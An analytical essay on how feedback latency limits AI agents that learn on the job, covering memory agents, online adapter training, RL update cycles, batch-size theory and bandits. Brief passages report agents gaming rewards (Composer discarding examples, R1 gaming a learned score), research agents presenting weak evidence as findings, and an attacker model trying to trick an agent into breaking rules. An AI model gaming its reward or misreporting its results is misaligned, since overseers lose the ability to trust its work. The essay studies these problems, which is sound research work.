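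Over five days, an average of 35.65% of FutureWorld's questions had no usable answer at the scheduled time, even though they were chosen to resolve the next day. Some websites hadn't published the result yet, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. FutureWorld discards those questions after a single attempt to find the answer. That leaves about 320 of each day's 500 questions for training and wastes the computing time spent on the other 180.

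Discarding examples caused trouble for Composer because the agent could choose which ones to make unusable. FutureWorld's agents can't do this, because a forecaster can't make a website publish late. Discarding questions could still distort the training mix, since any subject with slow sources would gradually drop out. Han and colleagues look up answers a day later for their daily test than for training, so that more are available. Doing the same in training would save some of the discarded questions but add another day's wait. The researchers leave better use of late outcomes to future work.

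### Learning by writing to memory

The memory agent built by Tablan and colleagues, which skips training and release, handled 97 banking tasks, each a conversation with a customer played by another language model. A program judged each attempt by comparing the bank's final database with the correct result. The agent went through the full set of tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. Both the memory agent and the one without memory could search about 700 bank policy documents.

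The agent wrote each rule in the form "when this happens, do that". If it knew only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Corrections gave it the right sequence of actions after a failure, much as a human expert might fix a ticket afterwards. The table shows the average success rate across the four rounds.

| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
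| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, verdict only | 10.3% | not run |
| Memory, verdict and corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Reading the other model's memory | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The averages understate the effect because the memory starts out empty. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 of the 97 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 26 to 48. Without memory, neither model improved. Corrections helped Mistral Large solve 22 tasks that it never solved without memory, while verdicts alone helped it solve 5 such tasks. But after solving a task, it was more likely to solve it again in the next round when it learned from verdicts alone (88% of the time) than from corrections (65%).

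Every task came up four times. The rules in memory helped when a situation recurred, but there is little sign that they helped with new ones. Results in the first round were no better than without memory, even though the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks by the end of that round. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, whose tasks each depend on a different rule. They also give fair reasons to think the memory didn't simply store the answers: each conversation runs differently, the rules describe situations and not particular tasks, and they help a model that didn't write them.

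When verdicts take longer than they did in this benchmark, an agent can repeat a mistake many times before it gets the first verdict. If the same request comes in λ times a day and the verdict takes w days, the agent handles about λw more of them before it can learn from the first. At 20 requests a day and a three-day wait, that is 60 requests, and writing the rule in one second instead of ten would not reduce that number. If the verdicts in the experiment had taken longer than a full round to arrive, the second round would have started with an empty memory and presumably gone no better than the first. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that signals in deployment arrive "late, missing, or wrong", but they didn't test any of those conditions.

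Written rules seem to stay useful longer than training data for the weights. Claude Sonnet 5 improved when given rules written by Mistral Large, a much weaker model. If a rule helps a different model, it should also help a later version of the same one. A developer could therefore add a lesson from a three-month-old failure without worrying much about which version had failed, provided the bank's policies hadn't changed since.

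### CLaaS

An agent's weights can also change while it works. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to a fixed model with 8 billion weights. One graphics processor ran the agent while another trained the adapter on the agent's recent rollouts and loaded each new version into the running system. There was no separate testing stage, so release took almost no time.

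The agent had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to trick it into breaking them. The attacker had up to three tries in each of 100 scenarios and learned from its successes. A program checked every reply immediately. Training ran in parallel with the scenarios. Each scenario took 30 to 60 seconds and each training step took 5 to 10 seconds, so the length of the scenarios limited the speed of learning.

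Before training, the agent resisted 27.2% of attacks. An agent that kept a running record of past attacks and verdicts in its instructions did no better, at 24.1%. Two standard methods for updating the weights reached 43.9% and 49.0%. Self-distillation did best, at 75.2%. In this method, a slowly changing copy of the model receives the written feedback on an attempt and produces a corrected reply, which the adapter learns to imitate. The method averaged 61.2% on scenarios it hadn't yet trained on.

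Text in the instructions failed here, while text in a memory worked well for the banking agent, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. The banking agent lacked particular facts, which a short rule can supply, whereas resisting an opponent that keeps changing its approach is more of a general skill. The record in CLaaS was also cruder, because it held raw feedback from past attempts and dropped the oldest entries when it ran out of space. The banking agent wrote condensed rules and searched for the relevant ones.

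CLaaS could learn this much from 100 scenarios partly because it used each rollout many times. With one standard method, the final success rate rose from 31.2% when rollouts expired after one update to 43.9% when they lasted for 25, but training collapsed at 50. Self-distillation still worked at 50. At 5 to 10 seconds a step, 25 updates take only two to four minutes. If scores took an hour to arrive and training continued at that speed on other data, every rollout would be far too old by the time it was scored. Fallah and colleagues didn't face this problem because their program graded each reply immediately.

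## Update cycles per year compared with training on automatic checks

Cursor's live loop takes five hours and FutureWorld's takes a day. When a program can score the work, a cycle takes minutes, because nothing has to happen outside the developer's computers. Over a year, that allows thousands of times as many cycles as waiting three months for each outcome. But the advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, and it applies only to qualities a program can check.

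### One step of the loop

An early large run of this kind produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It learned to solve mathematics, coding and logic problems from rewards alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the model writes 16 answers to each question. A program rewards each one for being correct, which it checks against the known solution or by running test cases, and for following the required format. The training system then compares each answer with the others in its group:

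$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i replaces Ψ, the score in the general update formula. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and have a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. After the update, the model moves on to the next questions.

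Each update used 512 answers to 32 questions. To save time, the system generated 8,192 answers in one round and divided them among 16 updates, so the last update used answers from the model as it was 15 updates earlier. Therefore, only a full round counts as a useful update cycle.

The run made 10,400 updates over 650 rounds. It took about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors (GPUs), according to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). That works out at about 69 seconds per update and 18 minutes per round. Running the test cases took significant time, but it overlapped with other stages, so it added little to the cycle. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

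### Timings for more recent runs

DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave each answer in a single reply. A coding agent needs many steps, but a cycle can still take less than half an hour. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) timed a run that trained a 125-billion-weight model on software tasks, using 32 GPUs. A cycle took 22.4 minutes on average. The training machine was busy for about 17 of those minutes and spent the rest waiting for rollouts.

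The agent worked on 672 rollouts at once and finished about 1,393 per cycle, which implies an average rollout took around 11 minutes. The system trained on only 1,026 of them. Most of the others came from groups in which every attempt got the same reward. Yao and He ran eleven steps to test the training system's speed, so their run doesn't show how much the model would improve.

Smaller models can be updated faster. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports runs of 200 updates on models with 4 and 9 billion weights. These runs took between 19.6 and 23.6 hours on six training GPUs, or six to seven minutes per update. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 15 billion weights on five kinds of problem. Training reached step 250 in about 36 hours on 64 GPUs, at 8.6 minutes and roughly 2,700 rollouts per step.

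Even at this speed, differences in delay distorted the training data. Pardinas and colleagues wanted 10% of the rollouts to involve function calling (writing correct tool calls) and 15% to be logic puzzles. Because some kinds of task finish sooner than others, function calling started at 20.5% and logic puzzles at 5.7%. They corrected this by choosing new questions more often from any kind that had fallen behind, which brought the shares to within a small fraction of a percentage point of the targets. A system that learns from live outcomes could correct the mix this way only if it could choose which tasks its customers brought.

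### When the task itself takes hours

Even with an automatic check, the agent has to do the work first. In machine-learning engineering, the agent writes a program that trains a model, and each trial run of the code can be slow. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 196 seconds per run on a set of standard tasks in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. An agent that runs its code 20 times in one attempt would spend over an hour waiting. Earlier researchers had allowed agents up to 24 hours per task.

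Zhou and colleagues had AI agents write 848 synthetic tasks with 50 to 200 data points each, compared with an average of about four million in the original tasks. A run then took 14 seconds, so 20 runs took less than five minutes. After training on these smaller tasks, the largest of their three models reached medal standard on six of 22 real tasks (27.3%), up from three (13.6%).

Other tasks are hard to shorten. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *QwenGyre*, trained agents to build whole software projects. A single rollout could last hours, with hundreds of actions and nearly a million tokens. Because the update compares rewards within a group, it can't use a group until the slowest rollout finishes. Training systems usually leave many GPUs idle during these waits, so Wang and colleagues built a scheduler that moves GPUs between rollouts and training as needed. It made training up to 1.85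 times as fast, but it can't make an individual rollout finish much sooner. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with a much smaller model in which rollouts took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs as training.

Some systems update the model without waiting for long tasks to finish. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes one that pauses an unfinished rollout when new weights arrive, then resumes it from the same point with the new weights. This allows more updates but doesn't shorten the time before the model can learn from a task's outcome. If a task takes eight hours and the weights change every 20 minutes, the model is updated 24 times before the task is scored, and none of those updates can use the score.

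### Cycles per year

The table uses Yao and He's 22.4 minutes as the example of training on automatic checks. The last column adds eight hours to every cycle to represent an agent that has moved on to tasks that take a full working day.

| Loop | Cycle time | Cycles a year | Automatic checks give | Cycles a year with tasks 8 hours longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | 22.4 minutes | 23,500 | – | 1,046 |
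| Fast user feedback | 5 hours | 1,752 | 13 times as many | 674 |
| Daily | 1 day | 365 | 64 times as many | 274 |
| Monthly | 1 month | 12 | 1,960 times as many | 11.9 |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 4 | 5,870 times as many | 3.99 |
| Yearly | 1 year | 1 | 23,500 times as many | 1.00 |

With the longer tasks, automatic checks allow only 1.6 times as many cycles as fast user feedback, down from 13 times. They allow 260 times as many as the quarterly loop, down from about 5,900 times. Longer tasks therefore remove most of the difference between automatic checks and user feedback that arrives within the hour, but they leave a very large gap between automatic checks and outcomes that take months.

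These figures are yearly rates, but few training runs last a year. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 650 rounds took just over eight days. They would take about four and a half months at five hours per round, and 162 years at one round per quarter. Wang and colleagues' largest model went through 48 training steps, which would take 12 years at one per quarter. An agent that learned from late outcomes might not need that many updates, especially if each one used more data.

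### How much data a cycle carries

The quarterly loop can have far more data per update. Each update in Yao and He's run used about a thousand rollouts, which would total 24 million in a year. A deployed agent that makes a million edits a day produces 365 million a year, or about 91 million per quarterly update. It would have 15 times as much data per year but roughly one six-thousandth as many updates. At 10,000 edits a day, it would have both less data and fewer updates per year.

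One live outcome also tends to be less informative than one automatic score. In training, the model can attempt the same question 16 times, and comparing the attempts controls for the question's difficulty. A customer normally receives only one edit, so if it fails, the developer can't easily tell whether the agent did badly or the task was unusually hard. Yao and He's system could also keep generating attempts until it had enough groups with mixed results, whereas a deployed agent only gets the work its users bring.

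Developers want an agent to be good at the work users bring, but training with automatic checks covers only tasks for which somebody has managed to write a check. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate that preparing one task for an agent that operates a computer takes an expert hours, because the instruction, starting state and scoring program must fit together. They automated the process to produce 32,112 tasks. One AI agent built the correct end state, and another wrote the scoring program without seeing how the first had done it, because a single agent doing both jobs tends to check for its own steps instead of the result. Many of the tasks take place in imitation web applications, because a training system can't reset a real website or inspect its internal state.

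### Work that passes and work that people accept

Automated tests can score code in seconds, but a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, also care about things the tests don't cover. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the code METR reviewed was ready to merge into the project. It had problems such as missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality.

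In METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers reviewed agent-written code that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software tasks. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents might have produced acceptable code if they had received review comments and a chance to revise, as a human programmer normally would.

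Those agents date from 2025 or earlier. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 the best score in its comparison, 49.1%. This suggests that meeting a maintainer's standards is still difficult for the best models, though the score isn't comparable with METR's figure, which covers only code that had already passed its tests.

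Fast cycles keep their full value for whatever the tests measure, so the fact that maintainers reject half the passing code doesn't mean each cycle is worth half as much. But suppose two edits pass every test, and one is clear while the other is too tangled to maintain. The tests don't measure this difference, so both edits get the same reward and the update favours them equally. Running another thousand cycles won't change that. Training will improve clarity only if clear code also happens to pass more often.

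Developers can add to the checks. A program can easily tell whether an edit comes with documentation and new tests, and a model trained to predict maintainers' decisions could score the rest, though the agent may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. DeepSeek trained the final R1 model partly on learned scores for general helpfulness and safety, but used them in only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that more steps could lead R1 to game the score. The limit was the number of updates R1 could take before the score stopped being a good guide, so a faster computer would only have reached it sooner.

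### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

If developers can run thousands of update cycles on work that a program can check, but only a few on other work, AI systems might improve much faster at the checkable work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this is happening and describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. They don't attribute it specifically to slow feedback. They are concerned that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results, and so could give a misleading picture of progress on other tasks.

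Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both of their papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. A repeat of one project with a different model and agent software had nearly all the same problems.

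Slow feedback doesn't explain these failures. The agents could get AI-written reviews of their drafts at any time. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews identified many of the faults the human reviewers found later, and none of them recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. They also finished with more than half their credit unspent. They had plenty of chances to improve the work within the six days but lacked the judgement to use them well. More frequent updates to the weights would help only if the reward reflected that kind of judgement.

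There are good reasons to doubt that this gap is growing, however. Kirgis and colleagues studied two papers at one point in time, which can show that a gap exists but not how it is changing. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models have since come out. Some of the failures were also easy to check automatically, such as exceeding the page limit and seeking outside reviews less often than instructed. A developer could write programs to reward an agent for following those instructions, so agents could learn part of "open-ended" research from fast automatic checks.

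That argument works less well for the most serious failure. The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, found little, and presented the result as a real finding. A program could penalise this only if it could recognise when the evidence is too weak to answer the question, which was much of the human reviewers' job. The gap may therefore narrow for the parts of research that a program can check but stay wide for choosing problems and judging evidence. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the same evaluation with successive models, which would show whether it does.

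They also don't regard slow feedback as fixed. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They argue that the next step is to ask which parts of drug testing could be faster, for example through computer simulation or regulatory changes.

### Effective horizon length

An older argument links slow feedback to the cost of training. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a long draft report on when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra introduced the "effective horizon length". This is the amount of data needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, the time a person would take to work through the same material. In simplified form, the estimate was

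$$C = F \times H \times S$$

where C is the total computation for training, F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length and S is the number of samples, which grows with the size of the model. For a model that predicts the next word, H is around a second. If a useful signal came only after half an hour of work, H would be 1,800 seconds and training would cost 1,800 times as much. Cotra considered horizons as long as years, which made some routes to advanced AI look extremely expensive.

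The idea has done badly as a multiplier on total training compute. Developers first train a large model to predict text, which gives feedback at every word, rather than starting with long tasks. They then use comparatively little reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In 48 steps of Wang and colleagues' QwenGyre run, a model with 2.4 trillion weights went from 52.5% to 58.5% on a benchmark of building software projects. The formula would imply an S in the billions or more for a model of that size, which would have made hours-long rollouts far too expensive. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because training on short horizons now seemed more likely to be enough.

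The idea is more reliable as a guide to how much compute each further improvement takes. A rollout of nearly a million tokens takes far more compute than a short answer but produces only one reward. Zhou and colleagues made reinforcement learning practical for machine-learning engineering by shortening the tasks, as the argument would suggest. It is also possible that the low-compute route works only for skills that existing text teaches well. People have published a huge amount of code, but much less about which of two reasonable-looking decisions turned out better a year later. If an agent has to learn such judgements from its own experience, long horizons could again require much more compute.

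Effective horizon length is separate from feedback latency, though, and one can be long while the other is short. The billing agent uses no computing power during the ninety-day wait to see whether its edit causes a bug, so the wait doesn't lengthen the horizon. Noise does lengthen it, because a developer would need about 6,000 half-hour edits from each version, or 3,000 hours of work per version, to detect a fall in the bug rate from 20% to 18% with reasonable confidence. A popular agent could do all of that work in a morning, but the developer would still have to wait three months to find out which version was better.

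## How much can be learned from a few large updates

An agent that makes a million edits a day can learn from about 91 million outcomes in each quarterly update. Whether this makes up for updating only four times a year depends on how much the extra data improves each update.

### Critical batch size

Training moves a model's weights along the gradient, the direction that raises its average score fastest. The true gradient is an average over all the work the agent might do, but a developer can only estimate it by averaging over a batch of B outcomes. If the batch is small, the estimate depends mostly on which tasks happened to be in it. Doubling a huge batch changes the estimate very little, because any other batch of that size would already give almost the same direction.

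McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where one case turns into the other. Suppose an update moves the weights along the estimated gradient by a step of size ε. The expected improvement is approximately

$$a\,\epsilon - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(b + \frac{c}{B}\right)\epsilon^2$$

Here a is the squared length of the true gradient, b measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move along it, and c measures the noise in a single outcome. Larger steps gain more at first but eventually overshoot. The best step size is a / (b + c/B), and it yields an improvement of

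$$\frac{a^2/2b}{1 + (c/b)/B}$$

With unlimited data, the improvement would be a²/2b. With B outcomes, each update achieves only part of that, so the model needs more updates to reach the same level. Averaged over a whole training run, this gives

$$K(B) = K_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

K(B) is the number of updates needed with B outcomes in each, and K_min is the number needed with unlimited data. B_crit is the critical batch size, roughly the average of c/b over the run. With B_crit outcomes per update, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data. Doubling the batch nearly halves the updates needed when the batch is well below B_crit, but mostly wastes data when it is well above.

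McCandlish and colleagues admit that the derivation makes "many unfounded assumptions", but in their experiments on image recognition, language modelling and computer games, c/b generally predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple image-compression network to more than 10 million observations for a team of agents playing the game Dota 2. In a typical run, the critical batch size grew at least tenfold as the model improved, because the gradient shrank while the noise stayed about the same.

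McCandlish and colleagues also expect larger critical batch sizes when rewards are rare or arrive only after many steps, as is true of most real-work outcomes. A renewal is a very noisy signal, but a popular agent can use its large volume of traffic to average away the noise. Noise increases only c, and therefore B_crit. It doesn't affect K_min, so even a large deployment still has to make at least K_min updates.

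Suppose the billing agent needs at least 100 updates to reach some level of skill. (The number is invented.)

| Outcomes per update | Updates needed | Time at 5 hours each | Time at one a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × B_crit | 1,100 | 229 days | 275 years |
| B_crit | 200 | 42 days | 50 years |
| 10 × B_crit | 110 | 23 days | 27.5 years |
| 100 × B_crit | 101 | 21 days | 25.3 years |

Increasing the data from B_crit to ten times that amount shortens the quarterly developer's total by 22 years. Another tenfold increase shortens it by about two more years, and no amount of data brings it below 25 years.

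### A test on language models

The 25-year figure depends entirely on the invented K_min. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Tencent study, reports measurements from actual training runs. The researchers trained a language model on mathematics problems, with eight answers to each question, and varied only the number of questions per update and the step size. The table shows what it took to reach about 77% on two years of the AIME competition. The last column converts the number of updates into a quarterly schedule.

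| Questions per update | Updates | Answers used | Hours of training | Time at one update a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 | 50 years |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 | 30 years |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 | 15 years |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 | 7.5 years |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 | 3.8 years |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 | 3 years |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 | 1.5 years |

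From 64 to 1,024 questions, the model learned about equally well from each answer, so larger batches simply meant fewer updates. At 2,048 and 4,096 it needed 60% more answers. (The counts are approximate, since Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals.)

Li and colleagues wanted to save computer time, so their best setting was 1,024 questions per batch. A larger batch would suit a developer who waits three months for each batch of outcomes. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 questions uses 60% more data but cuts the number of updates from 15 to six, which would save that developer more than two years. The number of updates was still falling at the largest batch, so the test never reached K_min, which can't have been much above six.

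This is far more encouraging than an assumed K_min of 100, but the conditions were favourable. The model was already good at mathematics, and every answer had a definite score. Li and colleagues also left out questions that the model always or never solved, and live work includes many tasks of both kinds.

A developer also has to set the learning rate, which controls the step size, correctly. Li and colleagues increased it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 questions without changing the learning rate, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60. Someone in a lab can try another rate the same afternoon, but in a quarterly feedback loop it could take three months to discover a badly chosen rate, unless a faster test reveals the problem.

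### Several steps in one cycle

K counts gradient steps, and the quarterly times above assume one step per cycle. Li and colleagues took one step per batch, but DeepSeek took 16 in each of R1-Zero's rounds. If the billing developer gets ten times B_crit outcomes every quarter, it can split them into ten batches of B_crit and take ten steps per quarter. At that batch size the agent needs 200 steps, so training takes 20 quarters, or five years, instead of 27.5 years. With still smaller batches, training time would approach ten quarters, the minimum that the supply of data allows.

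This calculation assumes that the tenth step helps as much as the first, although the data are off-policy by then. How many steps a developer can take on old data before further steps stop helping is a separate problem.

K_min also applies only to learning by gradient steps. Its derivation assumes that the gradient is reliable only near the current weights, and a better method might extract more from the same 91 million outcomes. Theorists study simpler problems to find limits that hold for every method.

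### Choosing among fixed options

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, each with an unknown average reward. The learner's regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. In the batched version, the learner sees results only at the end of each batch. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2016) was motivated by clinical trials, in which doctors treat a group of patients and use the results to design the next trial.

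With M batches over T trials, the best achievable regret grows in proportion to

$$T^{\,1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Perchet and colleagues proved this for two options, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended it to any number. The last column leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Batches | Exponent | Approximate regret over a million trials |
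|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| One per trial | 1/2 | 1,000 |

The two-batch case shows where these exponents come from. Out of T trials in total, the learner splits the first n equally between two options and uses the winner for the rest. The test loses at most about n in reward. It can miss a difference of about 1/√n between the options, and choosing wrongly would lose up to T/√n over the remaining trials. The two losses are equal when n is T to the power 2/3, or 10,000 out of a million. With a third batch, the learner can begin with about 2,700 trials, drop the options that are clearly worse, and run a longer test of about 136,000 trials on those that remain.

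After four batches, there is little left to gain. The number of batches needed to match a learner who sees each result immediately grows as log log T, where T is the number of trials. This is 2.6 for a million trials and 3.0 for a billion. Gao and colleagues also proved that choosing batch sizes along the way, instead of in advance, barely helps. If the learner must also take full advantage of cases in which one option is clearly better, the number of batches needed grows roughly as log T, which is about 14 for a million trials.

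A developer who needs only a few rounds can use a much longer outcome window in each one. In the invented example of slow bugs, the billing agent's patches looked safer than its rewrites for almost three months. After a full year, the measured bug rates would be 28.6% for patches and 15.0% for rewrites, and about 150 edits of each kind would be enough to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The developer could therefore learn that rewrites are safer from a single round of 300 edits and a year's wait, while 52 weekly rounds would keep favoring patches even with a million edits in each.

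The year's wait is still a problem. In the formula, the learner can begin with a small batch and move on as soon as it ends, but a busy agent has to keep working until the results are in. If it uses the worse method in the meantime, it keeps producing those bugs all year.

Some decisions about agents fit this description, such as which of ten candidate versions to release or which model should handle refund requests. The developer can give each option to a share of the customers and compare the results. Most training doesn't fit it, because the good options aren't listed at the start, and each version has to discover some of them for the next to build on.

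### Six rounds in an automated laboratory

A biology experiment shows what a few very large rounds can achieve when there are an enormous number of options. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. Small changes to the recipe can have large effects that are hard to predict. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design recipes, which robots mixed and measured. GPT-5 received the measurements and designed the next round.

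The six rounds took place over six months and used 146, 32, 64, 48, 62 and 128 plates. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, and the rounds tested 29,527 different recipes in total. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, which presumably includes tests outside the six rounds. The best recipe made a gram of the test protein for $422, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

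Waiting for outcomes took up very little of those six months. The mixtures usually incubated for 20 hours, whereas a round took about a month. Between rounds, people ordered new ingredients, adjusted solutions that the robots couldn't dispense accurately, and improved the cell extract. Most of this work would count as training and release in an agent's cycle, and faster engineering can shorten those steps. The last three rounds took only two months.

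Performance also didn't depend only on the size of the round. The first round was the largest, but GPT-5 designed its 7,502 recipes without having seen any results. The biggest improvement came in the fourth, which had only 48 plates. Buntz (2026) points out in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that the team had just given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. They had also improved the DNA and the cell extract, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the three earlier rounds. Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the previous record, told *Nature* that the new recipe was "broadly similar" to his team's.

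Part of the improvement did depend on having several rounds. GPT-5 kept suggesting ingredients that weren't on the laboratory's list, and several of them ended up in the best recipes. The team didn't order these until after the early rounds, so a larger first round would only have tested more combinations of the ingredients already on the list.

Still, each recipe was a single decision with a single measurement, so any recipe could have been tested in the first round if its ingredients had been available. Smith and colleagues didn't compare six rounds with two or twenty, but their result fits the bandit theory, in which a learner can learn a lot from a few large rounds. Long tasks are different, because some situations come up only after the agent has done well for a while.

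### Tasks with many stages

In a hypothetical job with 20 stages, an agent chooses from ten actions at each stage. One is right, and any other ends the job. An agent that knows nothing gets through the first stage one time in ten, the first two one time in a hundred, and the first six one time in a million. If it makes a million attempts before its first update, it will therefore learn the right actions for roughly the first six stages and almost nothing about the rest.

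Once the developer has released a version that handles those six stages, that version can start guessing at stage seven and reach about stage twelve over the next million attempts. At this rate the agent needs four deployments to learn the whole job. With a billion attempts per deployment, it advances nine stages at a time and needs three deployments. Learning the whole job from one deployment would take about 10²⁰ attempts.

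*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this. In the worst case, the number of deployments must be at least proportional to

$$\frac{H}{\log_d(NH)}$$

where H is the number of stages, N is the number of attempts per deployment, and d is the number of features needed to describe the agent's situation and action. More data helps only through the logarithm, so the number of deployments grows almost in step with the number of stages. This holds for every learning method, provided that N is large but not astronomically so. (Formally, N can grow only as a polynomial in H, d and the required accuracy.) The paper also gives an algorithm that needs only about H deployments, so the bound is close to the best possible in the setting it studies.

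The paper's example is medical treatment in several stages. If the first treatment doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, and doctors get too little data on how to handle the later stages. A sales agent that loses most customers in the first month would similarly struggle to learn how to win renewals.

The bound above applies when copies of the agent can try different things during the same deployment. If every copy must always act the same way in the same situation, the number of deployments grows as d × H. In the 20-stage job, each deployment would test a single action at the first unknown stage, and learning the job could take nearly 200 deployments. Language models normally choose their words with some randomness, which helps. But making an agent as predictable as possible, as customers may well prefer, reduces how much it can learn from each deployment.

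These are worst cases, and a modern agent rarely starts out guessing. If it had a 50% chance of choosing correctly at each stage, about one attempt in a million would get through all 20, so a single large deployment could reach every stage. At 90%, one attempt in eight would. The bound also weakens if agents can start in the middle of a job. A company could start some copies on projects that people had half finished, and those copies would learn about the later stages without first succeeding at the early ones.

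The number of deployments therefore seriously limits learning mainly on long tasks where the agent has little idea what works and can't practise the later parts separately. Running a company for several years might be such a task. Writing code probably isn't, because models are trained on so much text about it.

### Pooling experience from every copy

A person learns mostly from their own work, but a developer can train one model on the work of all its copies. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that once models can learn on the job, copies will work throughout the economy and combine what they learn, so that in effect one AI learns every job at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without better algorithms. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel imagines a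 model that improves every day from millions of sessions.

A single large update can carry lessons about many subjects, such as accounting, nursing and plumbing. The critical batch size doesn't limit how many subjects it covers, as long as each has enough data. Pooling data from many deployments also reveals rare events. If a fault appears once in 100,000 edits, an engineer who makes ten edits a day would come across it about once in 27 years, while an agent that makes a million a day would produce it about ten times a day.

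Pooling results across copies doesn't provide more rounds, however. An account manager who has seen ten annual renewals has had ten chances to try something, see how it worked and adjust. After ten years, a model with a million copies has also had ten. It gets far better evidence from each round, which may be enough if the job mostly involves choosing among known approaches. But if the model has to succeed at one stage to discover the next, all the copies will stop at about the same point and wait for the same results.

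Patel also expects diminishing returns, but because many copies will keep learning the same lessons. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that the first thousand AI consultants will each learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth very little that the others missed. Delayed outcomes would limit the gains even if every copy learned something new, because the developer can't use what they learn until the outcomes arrive. One commenter on the essay thinks that tens of thousands of copies could make up for AI needing much more data than a person does. The commenter makes an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

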